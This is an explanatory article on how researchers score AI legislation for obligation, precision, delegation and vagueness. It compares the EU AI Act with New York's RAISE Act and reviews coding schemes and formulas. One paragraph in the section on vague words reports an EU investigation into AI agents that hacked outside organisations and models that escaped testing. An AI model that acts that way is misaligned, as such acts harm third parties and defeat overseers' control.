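# Measuring the precision and enforceability of AI legislation across jurisdictions

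## What is being measured when a law is scored?

Scoring a law means reading its text under written instructions and turning what it contains into numbers. Political scientists and legal scholars first did this with treaties and with statutes on other subjects, and they now do it with laws on artificial intelligence (AI). The numbers usually record how firmly a text binds the people it addresses, how exactly it describes what they must do, and who may interpret and enforce it. AI became a subject for this work when governments moved from advice to law. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI regulation, dates this shift to the end of 2022, when generative AI spread and official strategies and voluntary guidelines began to give way to binding rules. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha similarly writes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that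 regulators around the world mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations, while the European Union (EU) opted for binding rules.

Two of the new laws require AI developers to report serious accidents involving their models. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other companies' products, to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422. Reporting* (2026) requires developers of "frontier" models, the most advanced ones, to report a critical safety incident to a state office "within seventy-two hours" of determining that one has occurred, or of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious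 physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

Which of the two laws is stricter depends on the aspect of strictness being measured, though New York's duty looks stricter because it includes a number.

Both reporting duties are binding, though the European one has applied since August 2025 and New York's starts on 1 January 2027. New York's is much more exact. In Europe, the provider first judges what delay is "undue", and the Commission can disagree. Providers may show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which sets specific deadlines. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days to report serious harm to a person's health. A company that signs the code therefore has less time to report a power-grid failure than it would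 in New York, but far more time to report an injury.

The last thing to measure is the penalty for a breach. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) puts the maximum European fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In New York, the state attorney general can sue for a civil penalty. A later New York State Senate bill to amend the penalty clause gives the maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The EU therefore has the heavier penalty, although New York's duty is more exact. Anyone who combines the two into a single strictness score has to choose how to weight exactness against the size of the penalty, and neither text provides a basis for that choice.

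Researchers score several aspects of a law separately. "Obligation" is how far a provision binds, "precision" is how exactly it states the conduct, and "delegation" is the authority it gives another body to interpret, fill in or enforce it. "Enforceability" covers what the text provides for detecting and correcting breaches.

### Rules, standards and vague words

Lawyers call New York's deadline a rule and Europe's a standard. Lawmakers fix a rule's content in advance, but they leave a standard's content for someone to settle when applying it. Economists treat the choice as a decision about when to spend resources on working out the details, before anyone acts or afterwards.

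Real provisions often mix rules and standards. New York's 72-hour deadline is a rule, but the period can start when the developer has facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief", which is a standard. Under the 2026 regulation amending the AI Act (Council of the EU, 2026), when a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a suspected breach, the Office must answer "without undue delay and in any event no later than four months". Here a rule sets the maximum time allowed under the standard. A scorer has to decide which phrase determines the score, and two careful people can decide differently.

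Legal language can be vague, ambiguous or complex, and these properties are easily confused. A phrase is *vague* when its boundary is unclear, so that competent readers can disagree about whether a case falls under it. A report the next morning involves no "undue delay" and a report a year later plainly does, but a report after six days, with engineers still tracing the cause, is open to argument. A phrase is *ambiguous* when it has two or more distinct meanings and the reader must pick one. New York's law joins two deadlines with "or", which a developer might read as setting the earlier deadline or as letting it meet either. Each reading is precise. *Complexity* only makes a text hard to read. One clause of the EU amendment lists more than a dozen cross-references to articles under which the Commission may adopt further rules, yet it contains hardly any vague words. A readability formula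 that counts long words and long sentences would rate that clause as difficult and "undue delay" as easy.

Whether a law applies to a case can depend on a vague term. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, October 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It is a borderline question whether a model that has escaped from a test is still being used for "research", and a fine could depend on the answer.

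### Binding, half-binding and not yet law

Hard law is legally binding, while soft law consists of official guidance, codes or strategies that are not. In everyday use, "regulation" can mean either. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* points to the United Kingdom's "pro-innovation approach to AI regulation", which contains no binding requirements, and warns that people who mistake soft law for hard law may believe they have protections that do not exist. The legal meaning of "regulation" also varies. In the United States, it is usually a rule made by an agency under a statute, while in the EU it is a top-level law that applies directly in every member state.

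A voluntary text can be more detailed than a binding one, as with the incident deadlines, where the voluntary code gives day counts and the binding Act does not. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), which compares eight jurisdictions, treats legal force and detail separately for this reason. In its account, Singapore can earn a high mark for spelling out a practice and a different one for whether anybody has to follow it. Japan, by contrast, has a statute, but under it officials can only request information, issue guidance and make non-compliance public. They cannot fine a private company.

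Hard law also comes in degrees. The AI Act used to require companies to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that, since the July 2026 amendment, companies need only take measures to support the development of that understanding. The duty is still binding, but a company whose staff lack that understanding is now less likely to have broken it.

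A few more terms describe where a text stands and who acts on it:

- A *bill* is a proposal before a legislature, and a *statute* is a bill that has become law.
- An *implementing decree*, which some systems call a regulation or a delegated act, is a binding text that a government or agency issues under a statute to fill in its details.
- A *regulator* is the public body that supervises compliance.
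- A *sanction* is the penalty for a breach.
- A *private right of action* is the right of an affected person to sue without waiting for the regulator. New York's AI law gives none, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* notes, so everything depends on the attorney general.

These stages can mislead a scorer. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she and the legislature had already agreed to rewrite it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* records. The new text repealed the old article and, among other changes, defined the large developers with the heaviest duties by revenue instead of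 computing power. Anyone who scored the Act in January 2026 therefore scored a signed statute that the governor and legislature had agreed to replace. The law may change again. In May 2026 a state senator introduced *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), which would require the state office to adopt minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks by July 2028. If enacted, the bill would immediately add a good deal of delegation, but very little precision until the office wrote the standards.

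### Law on paper and law in practice

Everything so far concerns a law's text, which legal scholars have long distinguished from what officials, courts and companies do with it. Enforceability is a property of the wording, while the *enforcement record* is what authorities, courts and claimants have done under the law.

The European reporting duty shows how far a law's text can be from its enforcement. The duty began to apply in August 2025, but *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) notes that the Commission could investigate, order corrections and impose fines only from 2 August 2026. Days before those powers began, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. The preamble to the 2026 amendment calls for "a sufficient number of permanent personnel" at the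 AI Office, but a scorer could give credit for that phrase without learning whether the office had hired anyone. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

A score of a law's text is evidence about the text. It can show that a law gives a regulator the power to fine, but not that the regulator has ever used it. For example, Article 55 contained the phrase "without undue delay" in both September 2025 and September 2026, so a reader would have given it the same mark for precision each time. Over that year, a provider's chance of hearing from the AI Office went from roughly zero to a real possibility. Nor does a low score prove that companies ignore a law. A Japanese firm may well follow official guidance because it does not want the government to publicise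 its refusal. Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and do not estimate enforcement success or policy outcomes, but readers of country rankings are apt to forget it.

### What counts as one law

Before scoring anything, a researcher has to choose whether to score a single provision, a whole statute, or everything a country has issued on the subject, and this choice can reverse a ranking.

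The choice of what to score can change which jurisdiction ranks as more precise, even when the laws stay the same. One example is whether the EU or the United States specifies more exactly when AI developers must report an incident. If the unit is one binding provision, and New York's stands for the United States, the United States scores higher, because New York sets a 72-hour deadline while the EU requires reporting "without undue delay". If the unit is the whole set of national instruments, the method of Prabhakar and colleagues excludes state law unless the researcher states otherwise. The EU then scores higher, because the day counts in its voluntary code are included, while the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute to replace New York's law. If state law is included, the two are close again, with a binding deadline in one state and voluntary deadlines across the EU.

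The ranking of Japan and Singapore also depends on what is compared. Japan has an AI statute, while Singapore relies on non-binding frameworks alongside sectoral law. A comparison of AI statutes would therefore have nothing to score in Singapore, but a comparison of how fully each government describes good practice may well favour it. Scoring a single statute can also leave out relevant rules. South Korea's rules on automated decisions are partly in its data-protection law, and a scorer who read only the AI statute would miss that part.

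Prabhakar and colleagues have researchers list every instrument and fix a cutoff date before scoring, to stop them from picking the most flattering document. The date matters as much as the list. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* was meant to cover only binding instruments, but its five cases included a Brazilian bill and a US executive order that President Trump had revoked in January 2025.

The right unit to score depends on how the score will be used. People comparing countries, such as a company deciding where to launch a product or a citizen wondering how well protected they are, need a score for each country's whole set of laws, because one law may fill a gap in another. Drafters need scores for single provisions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how New York's legislators rewrote their Act partly to bring it closer to California's,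 and a clause-by-clause comparison shows where two texts still differ. Researchers studying whether law works have the most demanding use. To test whether vague duties go unenforced, they must score vagueness from the wording alone, in the version in force at the time, because a score influenced by the enforcement record would itself create the link they are testing for.

### The laws that recur

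Seven laws or sets of rules come up repeatedly in this field, and their status is given here as of December 2026. The EU AI Act is an EU regulation in force since August 2024. Its duties on general-purpose models already apply, and most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, start in December 2027 or August 2028. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since 22 January 2026, and Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, are national statutes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, are state statutes. New York City's Local Law 144, on automated hiring tools, is a city ordinance that the city has enforced since July 2023. China's rules for generative AI are interim measures that the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued in 2023. They are binding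 but rank below a statute, and as of August 2026 China had no general AI law.

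## How do researchers score obligation, precision and delegation?

Obligation, precision and delegation come from *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), which used them to define "legalization", or how law-like a treaty or other international arrangement is. Many political scientists disregarded international law because no central authority can force states to obey it, and the paper proposed a definition that did not depend on such force.

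A rule or commitment creates an obligation if it legally binds a state or other actor, so others can judge that actor's behaviour by legal procedures and arguments. A precise rule leaves no doubt about the conduct it covers. Delegation gives third parties, such as courts, authority to apply the rules, settle disputes and possibly make further rules.

Abbott and colleagues left compliance out of their definition of legalization so that researchers could test whether legalization increases compliance. They also left out how demanding a rule is, which people often confuse with how precise it is. In their example, a rule to "drive slowly" is less precise than a limit of 55 miles per hour, but it may slow traffic more if drivers who normally do 50 take "slowly" to mean 40.

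### The scales

Each dimension is a matter of degree, and Abbott and colleagues list indicators for each from high to low. Their obligation scale has six levels, all of which occur in real international documents.

| Obligation, from high to low | Example |
|---|---|
| Unconditional duty, in language that shows an intent to create binding law | The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations makes a mission's archives "inviolable at any time" |
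| "Political" treaty with unstated conditions | Treaties that states expect one another to drop if their interests change |
| Duty with reservations, conditions or an escape clause | Arms control treaties that let a party withdraw to protect its "supreme interests" |
| Hortatory duty, which asks for an effort | International Monetary Fund members must "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies |
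| Recommendation, or a norm from a body that has no power to make law | Declarations of the UN General Assembly |
| Explicit denial of any intent to create binding law | The 1992 forest principles, whose title includes the words "Non-Legally Binding" |

Precision has five levels. Rules at the first and most precise level are determinate and leave only narrow questions of interpretation. Second-level rules leave substantial but limited questions, and third-level rules leave broad areas of discretion. The fourth level consists of standards, which have meaning only in relation to a specific situation. Provisions at the fifth level are so open that nobody can determine whether conduct complies. The EU's deadline for AI incident reports, "without undue delay", is a standard and so ranks near the bottom, though it would be much more precise if a court had decided many cases about delay.

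Delegation needs two scales because deciding disputes and making rules are different powers. The scale for disputes starts with courts that issue binding decisions, have general jurisdiction and let private parties bring cases. It then runs down through courts with limited powers, binding arbitration, non-binding arbitration, mediation and organised bargaining to pure political bargaining. The scale for rule-making runs from bodies that issue binding regulations and enforce them centrally, through those that set coordination standards, those that monitor and publicise, and those that only recommend, to forums where states can negotiate.

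These rankings have no numbers, so they don't show whether the step from a binding arbitrator to a non-binding one is as large as the step from mediation to bargaining. The authors wrote that none of the dimensions "can be fully operationalized", and that precision in particular is hard to grade except roughly. They mention that an earlier scholar, John King Gamble, applied a four-point scale of "concreteness" to treaties without describing the four points. Anyone who wants scores that a second reader could reproduce has to describe each point on the scale first.

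### Eight combinations

If each dimension is simply high or low, there are eight possible combinations. Abbott and colleagues found an example for every one.

| Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property |
| High | Low | High | The original competition rules of the European Economic Community |
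| High | High | Low | The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer |
| Low | High | High (moderate) | Agenda 21, the UN's 1992 plan for sustainable development |
| High | Low | Low | The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer |
| Low | Low | High (moderate) | The World Bank |
| Low | High | Low | The 1975 Helsinki Final Act on European security |
| Low | Low | Low | The balance of power between states |

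The rows run roughly from most to least legalized, with obligation weighted most heavily, then delegation, then precision. The authors warn against reading this as a strict ranking. They consider the vague European competition rules nearly equal to the top row, because courts and regulators turned them into a detailed body of law over time, as American courts did with the Sherman Antitrust Act's ban on "conspiracies in restraint of trade". They also think the Helsinki Final Act, which is exact but not binding, could reasonably rank above the High Commissioner on National Minorities, a European conflict-prevention office that shares a row with the World Bank.

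The table is based on the claim that the three dimensions are conceptually independent, meaning that drafters can combine any level of one with any level of another. In practice, some combinations are rare. Judges almost never have authority over non-binding rules, which explains the word "moderate" in two rows.

Obligation and precision are also hard to separate when a provision is very vague. If a provision is so general that nobody can assess compliance, its legal force is doubtful. According to the US State Department's manual, very vague undertakings often indicate that the parties did not intend a binding commitment. A scorer who gives such a clause low scores on both precision and obligation because it is vague has counted one fact twice. If many scorers do this, the two dimensions will appear correlated across laws even where the drafters chose them separately.

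### Why lawmakers may prefer softer law

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, a companion article by Abbott and Snidal, two of the five authors, argues against treating the top row as the best. It also introduces a shorthand that allows for intermediate cases. A capital letter stands for a high level of obligation (O), precision (P) or delegation (D), a small letter for a moderate level, and a dash for a low one. The intellectual property agreement is {O,P,D} and the Vienna ozone convention is {O,-,-}. With three levels per dimension, there are 27 possible combinations instead of eight.

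The letters for delegation have fairly definite meanings. An institution with strong powers to judge cases or administer independently gets D. One that gathers substantial information, monitors, or offers non-binding arbitration gets d. A consultative body that helps governments bargain gets a dash, so a dash means low delegation rather than none.

Abbott and Snidal give four advantages of softer law. It is easier to agree on, because governments put more care and effort into negotiating a binding and exact text. It intrudes less on sovereignty. It makes compromise easier between parties that want different things. It also helps when governments cannot foresee how a commitment will work out, because they can start with a loose one and tighten it after they learn more. The ozone agreements developed this way. The 1985 convention was binding but mostly general, and two years later states added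 the Montreal Protocol, which has exact, detailed rules.

Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, accept the three-part definition but argue that earlier writers overlooked how often states promote one instrument to undermine another. A state that dislikes a binding agreement may sponsor guidelines elsewhere that contradict it. Their example is the dispute between the United States and the EU over genetically modified food. A low score for obligation may therefore reflect caution about an unfamiliar subject, a failure to agree, or an attempt to weaken another rule, and a scorer cannot tell which from the text alone.

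### Does the scheme measure law or paperwork?

Finnemore and Toope (2001), in *Alternatives to "Legalization"*, argued that the scheme treats a few formal features of law as the whole of law. They thought "legal bureaucratization" would be a better name for what it describes. The introduction to the special issue in which the scheme appeared, by Goldstein, Kahler and colleagues, opens with a European Court of Human Rights ruling and a war crimes tribunal's indictment of Slobodan Milošević. Finnemore and Toope considered these examples typical of an approach that presented law as courts and treaties and almost entirely left out custom.

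Their objection is strongest against precision and delegation. Countries often settle their sea boundaries based on "equity", a very imprecise legal term, and they largely respect the results. Outside Europe, human rights law influences governments without any compulsory court. Much of environmental law works through shared information and voluntary compliance. All three bodies of law would score low on at least one dimension, but according to Finnemore and Toope, they all affect what states do.

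They also said that the scheme's definition of obligation is circular. It identifies a legal obligation by the procedures and arguments that the obligation brings into play, which leaves unexplained why anyone feels bound. They explain this feeling by legitimacy, and argue that people are more likely to feel bound by rules that are clear, public, stable and possible to obey, that match what officials do, and that they helped make. Simmons and Steinberg (2006) reprint the article in *International Law and International Relations*, three chapters after the scheme it criticises.

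The reply, *Response to Finnemore and Toope* (2001), argues mainly that the critics offer no alternative concept that is both as broad as they want and coherent. It also rejects the charge of formalism, describing the original argument as dynamic and concerned with process, and invites the critics to design research that would test their claims.

The reply is persuasive on measurement. Two readers can check whether a clause contains a deadline, while measuring legitimacy would require surveys or interviews with the people the law addresses. The sea-boundary cases are still a problem for anyone who uses the scores to predict behaviour, because they combine low precision with high compliance. The scheme is best used only to describe formal features, and other research has to establish their effects. Abbott and colleagues called it a "working definition" and said that politics continues at every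 level of legalization.

### Moving the scheme from treaties to statutes

Abbott and colleagues treated national statutes as the model of hard law. Their example is an act of Congress that caps emissions of a pollutant. The act binds everyone in the United States and sets an unambiguous limit, and courts can interpret it and an agency can enforce it. This makes it hard to compare statutes with one another, because nearly all of them start at the top of the scales. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and South Korea's AI Basic Act would all score "high" for obligation. Courts can also hear disputes under all three, so the dispute settlement scale does little more to distinguish them.

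Some lawyers would say that this exposes a mistake in the scheme. Shaffer and Pollack report legal scholar Jan Klabbers's view that law cannot be "more or less binding", so the idea of degrees of obligation is confused. A scorer can accept this for whole statutes without losing anything, because the variation is in the individual provisions, which may be fully binding but require very little.

Suppose a country passes an AI Safety Act that creates an AI Safety Office. This Act is invented, but its wording is of a familiar kind:

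- "A developer **shall** report a serious incident to the Office within 72 hours."
- "A developer **shall endeavour** to test its model for dangerous abilities before release."
- "A developer **may** ask the Office for advice on testing."
- "The Office **may** set technical standards for testing."

The reporting clause creates an unconditional duty. The testing clause corresponds to the Monetary Fund members' duty to "endeavor". A developer would break it by making no effort, but not by trying and failing. The clause on advice imposes no duty on the developer.

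The last clause also uses "may", but it belongs under delegation because it gives a public body the power to write rules that developers must later follow. A scorer who went by the word alone would give it the same low score for obligation and miss the delegation. A codebook for statutes therefore has to state whose obligation scorers are measuring, and scorers have to identify the subject of each sentence before they look at the verb.

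Looking for "shall" is not enough either. The EU's July 2026 amendment kept the AI literacy duty mandatory but weakened it by changing what companies must do. Conditions also weaken a duty. Abbott and colleagues rank contingent duties below unconditional ones, and cite the 1994 climate convention, under which countries must act only after considering their own "priorities, objectives, and circumstances". The equivalent in a technology statute is a phrase such as "where technically feasible".

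Low precision also has different consequences in treaties and statutes. Under most treaties, the states bound by a vague rule also interpret it. Under a statute, the company first decides what a vague duty requires, but a regulator or court can overrule it. The same low score for precision can therefore mean that the states bound by a treaty have a lot of freedom, or that the officials enforcing a statute have a lot of power.

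### Why the scores should not be added together

A high score on precision can lower the score on delegation, because exact wording leaves less for others to decide. Bradley and Kelley (2008) point out in *The Concept of International Delegation* that a more exact text counts as more legalized but may delegate less authority. Abbott and colleagues give the example of the 1998 Rome conference that created the International Criminal Court, where the United States pressed for "clear, precise, and specific definitions" of each crime to avoid giving the court broad authority.

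Adding the three scores together can hide a change in the law. Suppose a scorer gives each provision 0, 1 or 2 on each dimension. A duty to report "within 72 hours" gets 2 for obligation, 2 for precision and 0 for delegation. A duty to report "within a period that the Office sets" gets 2 for obligation, 0 for precision and 2 for delegation. Both total 4. If the legislature replaces the open wording with the fixed deadline, the total stays at 4, although the Office has lost a power and developers now know their deadline.

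The total can also differ between statutes that impose the same requirements. Once the Office has announced a period of 72 hours, a developer faces the same deadline under either version. Abbott and colleagues accept both routes to precision, describing highly legalized institutions as having rules that are precise or that delegated authority can make precise. An additive index gives separate points for each route, so a statute that fixes some deadlines and lets an agency fix others scores higher than one that fixes them all.

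A single score for delegation is also weak because it covers many kinds of power. Bradley and Kelley distinguish eight that states may grant to an international body: to legislate, adjudicate, regulate, monitor and enforce, set agendas, do research and give advice, implement policy, and delegate again to someone else. They also separate the type of authority from its extent, which depends on the legal effect of the body's decisions and on how independent the body is. This distinction applies easily to AI law. An expert panel that advises a minister and an office that can order a model off the market both receive authority from the legislature, but a company would hardly see them as alike. Reporting the three scores separately, with a note of who received which power, preserves information that is lost when the scores are added together.

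### Discretion as a formula

Political scientists who study legislatures had been measuring delegation in statutes separately, and for a different reason. Legislators delegate decisions to agencies because agencies have more time and expertise, but an agency may then pursue its own aims, a problem known as bureaucratic drift. Legislators can respond by limiting the power they grant. These researchers therefore measure how much discretion an agency has left after those limits.

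The best-known measure comes from David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran's book *Delegating Powers* (1999), which studied how the US Congress delegates to the executive. Vannoni, Ash and Morelli (2020), in *Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts*, set out how it works. Scorers count the provisions in a statute (M) and those that delegate policy authority (D). The delegation ratio is r = D/M. They then take a list of limits that a legislature could impose on an agency, K in number, and count how many this statute does impose (C). The constraint ratio is c = C/K. Discretion is the delegated share minus the part that the limits take back:

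discretion = r − (c × r) = r(1 − c)

With no limits, c is 0 and discretion equals r. If the legislature imposes every limit on the list, c is 1 and discretion is 0, however many powers the law gives the agency.

Suppose the invented AI Safety Act has 20 provisions, and 6 of them give the Office authority. The Act imposes 4 of the 10 possible limits listed in the codebook: the Office must consult the public, report to parliament every year, stay within a spending cap, and let companies appeal. Then r is 6/20 = 0.30, c is 4/10 = 0.40, and discretion is r × (1 − c) = 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18.

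| Version of the Act | r | c | r(1 − c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6/20 = 0.30 | 4/10 = 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Parliament replaces one of the Office's powers with a fixed rule | 5/20 = 0.25 | 4/10 = 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Parliament leaves the powers alone but gives itself a veto over the Office's rules | 6/20 = 0.30 | 5/10 = 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Drafters add ten definitions to the original | 6/30 = 0.20 | 4/10 = 0.40 | 0.12 |

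The fixed rule and the veto lower discretion by the same amount, which is useful if the aim is only to measure how free the Office is. The definitions lower the score by a third, which is harder to defend because they neither remove a power nor add a limit. The formula also weights every delegation equally, so a power to approve each new model before release counts as much as a power to design the reporting form.

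A less obvious gap is that the formula misses some authority delegated through vague words. If the Act requires developers to report "without undue delay" and mentions no agency, a scorer counts that clause as not delegating, even though in practice the Office and the courts will decide what delay is undue. The clause enters the formula only through M, where it makes discretion look smaller. AI laws rely heavily on words like "appropriate" and "reasonable", so r probably understates how much they leave to others, unless a separate precision score accompanies it.

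The measure has nevertheless produced results that fit the theory behind it, with lawmakers giving more freedom to agents they had less reason to distrust. According to Vannoni and colleagues, Epstein and O'Halloran found that Congress delegates less when different parties control the legislature and the presidency. Fabio Franchino applied the same approach to European law in 2004 and found that the Council of Ministers, where national governments sit, delegates more to the Commission when the governments' preferences are close together.

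### Length as a sign of detail

Counting provisions by hand takes a long time. In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), John Huber and Charles Shipan used a much quicker measure, the length of the text. For the American part of the book, they collected state statutes on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They treated longer statutes as more detailed, and therefore as stronger attempts by the legislature to restrict its officials.

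They knew that length was a crude measure, so they also read the statutes and separated policy language, which specifies what an agency must do, from procedural language, which requires it to write a report, consult a group or meet a deadline. In their view, procedural language constrains an agency less, because an official can meet every such requirement and still choose the policy. Two statutes of equal length can therefore leave very different amounts of discretion, depending on how much of the text is policy language.

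Length also treats boilerplate the same as a prohibition, as Vannoni and colleagues point out. Extra text can also give an agency more freedom. Adding ten clauses that begin "The Office may" to the invented Act would give its Office more power, but the length proxy would show less discretion.

Huber and Shipan could disregard some of these worries in the Medicaid study because the statutes all dealt with one programme in one country and one language. Comparisons of AI laws lack these advantages. The EU AI Act covers banned practices, job-application software and general-purpose models, and it begins with a long preamble of a kind American statutes lack. New York's RAISE Act covers only the developers of the most advanced models. A difference in word count between the two mostly reflects scope and drafting custom.

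### Teaching software to count delegation

Several teams have tried to automate the hand-coded measures. They want to score decades of legislation instead of a few hundred acts, and to spare human coders the many small judgements about what counts as a constraint.

Anastasopoulos and Bertelli (2019), in *Understanding Delegation Through Machine Learning*, trained software to score provisions using Franchino's European data, in which people had already marked the provisions that grant authority and those that constrain it. They applied the software to all EU directives and regulations enacted between 1958 and 2017. To test it, they trained it on a random 10 percent of the hand-coded provisions, and its scores reproduced an important finding of the original study. That is good evidence that the scores are usable for studying averages across many laws. It is weaker evidence about any single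 law, because errors that cancel out over thousands of provisions may not cancel out within one statute.

Vannoni and colleagues wrote rules instead of training on examples. Their software first parses each sentence to find its subject, its verb and the relation between them, and then assigns the sentence to a category:

- a *delegation* if the subject "shall", "must" or "will" do something, or if the text requires or expects it to;
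- a *constraint* if the subject "shall not" act, or if the text prohibits it from acting;
- a *permission* if the subject "may" or "can" act, or if the text allows it to;
- an *entitlement* if the subject "shall be" treated in some way, or keeps a power.

Unlike a method that counts words, the parser finds the subject of the sentence. A search for "governor shall" also picks up sentences that delegate nothing, and it consistently returned more matches than the parser did across American state laws from 1900 to 2010.

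The validation results were mixed. The authors ran the software on more than 150 European acts that Franchino had coded by hand. The machine counts accounted for 44 percent of the variation in his counts of delegations but only 6 percent in his counts of constraints. The software also found about twice as many delegations as he had, probably because he treated repetitive statements as one. In a separate blind check on American statutes, its coding of delegations matched that of human readers more than 80 percent of the time, a figure not corrected for chance. The authors suggest that the coding of European constraints was itself subjective. That may be right, but until someone shows it, only r can be automated tolerably well, and the formula also needs c.

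They then used the software on the laws of all 50 American states. In their study of bureaucracy from 1900 to 2000, they examined what happened after a state introduced a merit system, which stops politicians from dismissing officials at will. Legislators who can no longer punish officials afterwards might write more detailed instructions beforehand. The number of legal provisions rose by about 15 percent, with a wide uncertainty range of roughly 1 to 30 percent. In one of the alternative models, the effect falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The outcome is also a total for each two-year session, so a legislature that passed more laws would raise it even if none of them were more detailed.

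Their other study measured delegation to governors from 1935 to 2010. They could not use the full formula because nobody could list every possible constraint for 50 states and a century of law. Instead, they divided constraints by the total number of statements, which replaces C/K with C/M. If 4 of the invented Act's 20 provisions are constraints, it scores 0.30 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.24, compared with 0.18 under the original formula. In a whole session's legislation, sentences that constrain the governor are a tiny fraction of the total, so the constraint term barely lowers the score. Legislatures delegated more when one party held both chambers and the governorship, as earlier work had found, and the result held when the researchers left constraints out of the score.

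The two studies treat the same kind of sentence in opposite ways. The study of merit systems counts "the agency shall act" as another legal provision, and therefore as a sign of less discretion, while the study of governors counts "the governor shall act" as a delegation, which raises the score. Both readings are defensible because an order to do something both authorises and commands it, but a user of the software has to choose one.

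The treatment of "may" is a bigger problem for AI laws. "The Office may set technical standards" is the most important grant of power in the invented Act, but these rules treat it as a permission, which the delegation score ignores. EU legislation often grants such powers with the phrase "is empowered to adopt delegated acts", but "empower" is not on the list of delegation verbs. The rules also count "The Office shall publish an annual report" as a delegation, although it is closer to a constraint. Anyone applying the method to the AI Act would need to rewrite the rules for European drafting. Pagano, Franchino and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Delegation and Constraints in Legislative Texts*, are working on a version for EU law that combines rules with software for recognising named bodies, which helps when a text divides powers among many authorities.

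Anastasopoulos and Lian (2025), in *Delegation Across Democracies*, combine the two approaches. They further train language models adapted to legal text, including LegalBERT, to recognise provisions that delegate, and keep hand-written language patterns so that people can see why a provision qualifies. They tested the method on landmark American statutes and report high accuracy even with modest computing power. In principle, such a model can learn that "may set standards" delegates when the subject is an agency but not when it is a company. Fixed lists of verbs handle this distinction badly.

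The title refers to democracies in general, but the test covers only one. Vannoni and colleagues had already warned that documents labelled in one legal system may not help a machine analyse documents from another. To score South Korea's AI Basic Act or the EU AI Act this way, a team would first have to hand-code a sample of each, in the language it intends to score, and compare the results.

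## Can software measure how vague a law is?

Software can measure several features of a law's wording, but most of them are only loosely related to vagueness. A phrase is vague when it is unclear which cases it covers, and the simplest programs count words without testing how they apply to cases. More capable programs analyse grammar, and the newest use language models, which can follow written scoring instructions much as a research assistant would.

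### Counting vague words

Osnabrügge and Vannoni (2024), in *Quality of legislation and compliance*, subtract the percentage of concrete words in a law from the percentage of vague ones:

vagueness = 100 × (vague words − concrete words) / all words

The words come from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a general dictionary for analysing text. It has 178 entries for vague words, such as "may", "or" and "perhaps", and 113 for concrete words, such as "all", "must" and "never". The average score across 21 EU directives was 1.9, and the highest was 4.6.

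Article 93 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, can serve as a test. It begins "Where necessary and appropriate, the Commission may request providers to" and then lists three measures. The last is to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Joined together, the two parts make a sentence of 22 words. "May" and "or" are on the vague list and "necessary" is on the concrete list, so the score is:

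100 × (2 − 1) / 22 = 4.5

This score is almost as high as that of the vaguest directive in the sample, although scores vary far more for single sentences than for whole laws. It is high because of "may" and "or", which are not vague here. "May" clearly gives the Commission a power, and "or" separates the measures it can request. The real uncertainty is about when a request is "necessary and appropriate", but "necessary" lowers the score and "appropriate" has no effect on it.

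The formula counts obligation as precision. If the legislature replaced "may" with "must", the score would fall from 4.5 to −4.5. The Commission would then have a duty instead of a power, but the conditions for acting would be as unclear as before.

The example sentences in Osnabrügge and Vannoni's appendix have the same problem. One of the sentences scored as least vague, at −15.38, requires certain conditions to be "objective, transparent, proportionate and non-discriminatory". Its score is that low because its 13 words include "all" and "must". Lawyers could argue at length about what "proportionate" means, but the measure counts the word as neither vague nor concrete.

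The formula also gives the same score, zero, to the two deadlines for reporting AI incidents, "without undue delay" and "within seventy-two hours", because none of their words are on either list. The longer phrase in the EU's 2026 amendment, "without undue delay and in any event no later than four months", adds a fixed limit but scores as vaguer, at 8.3, because it contains "any".

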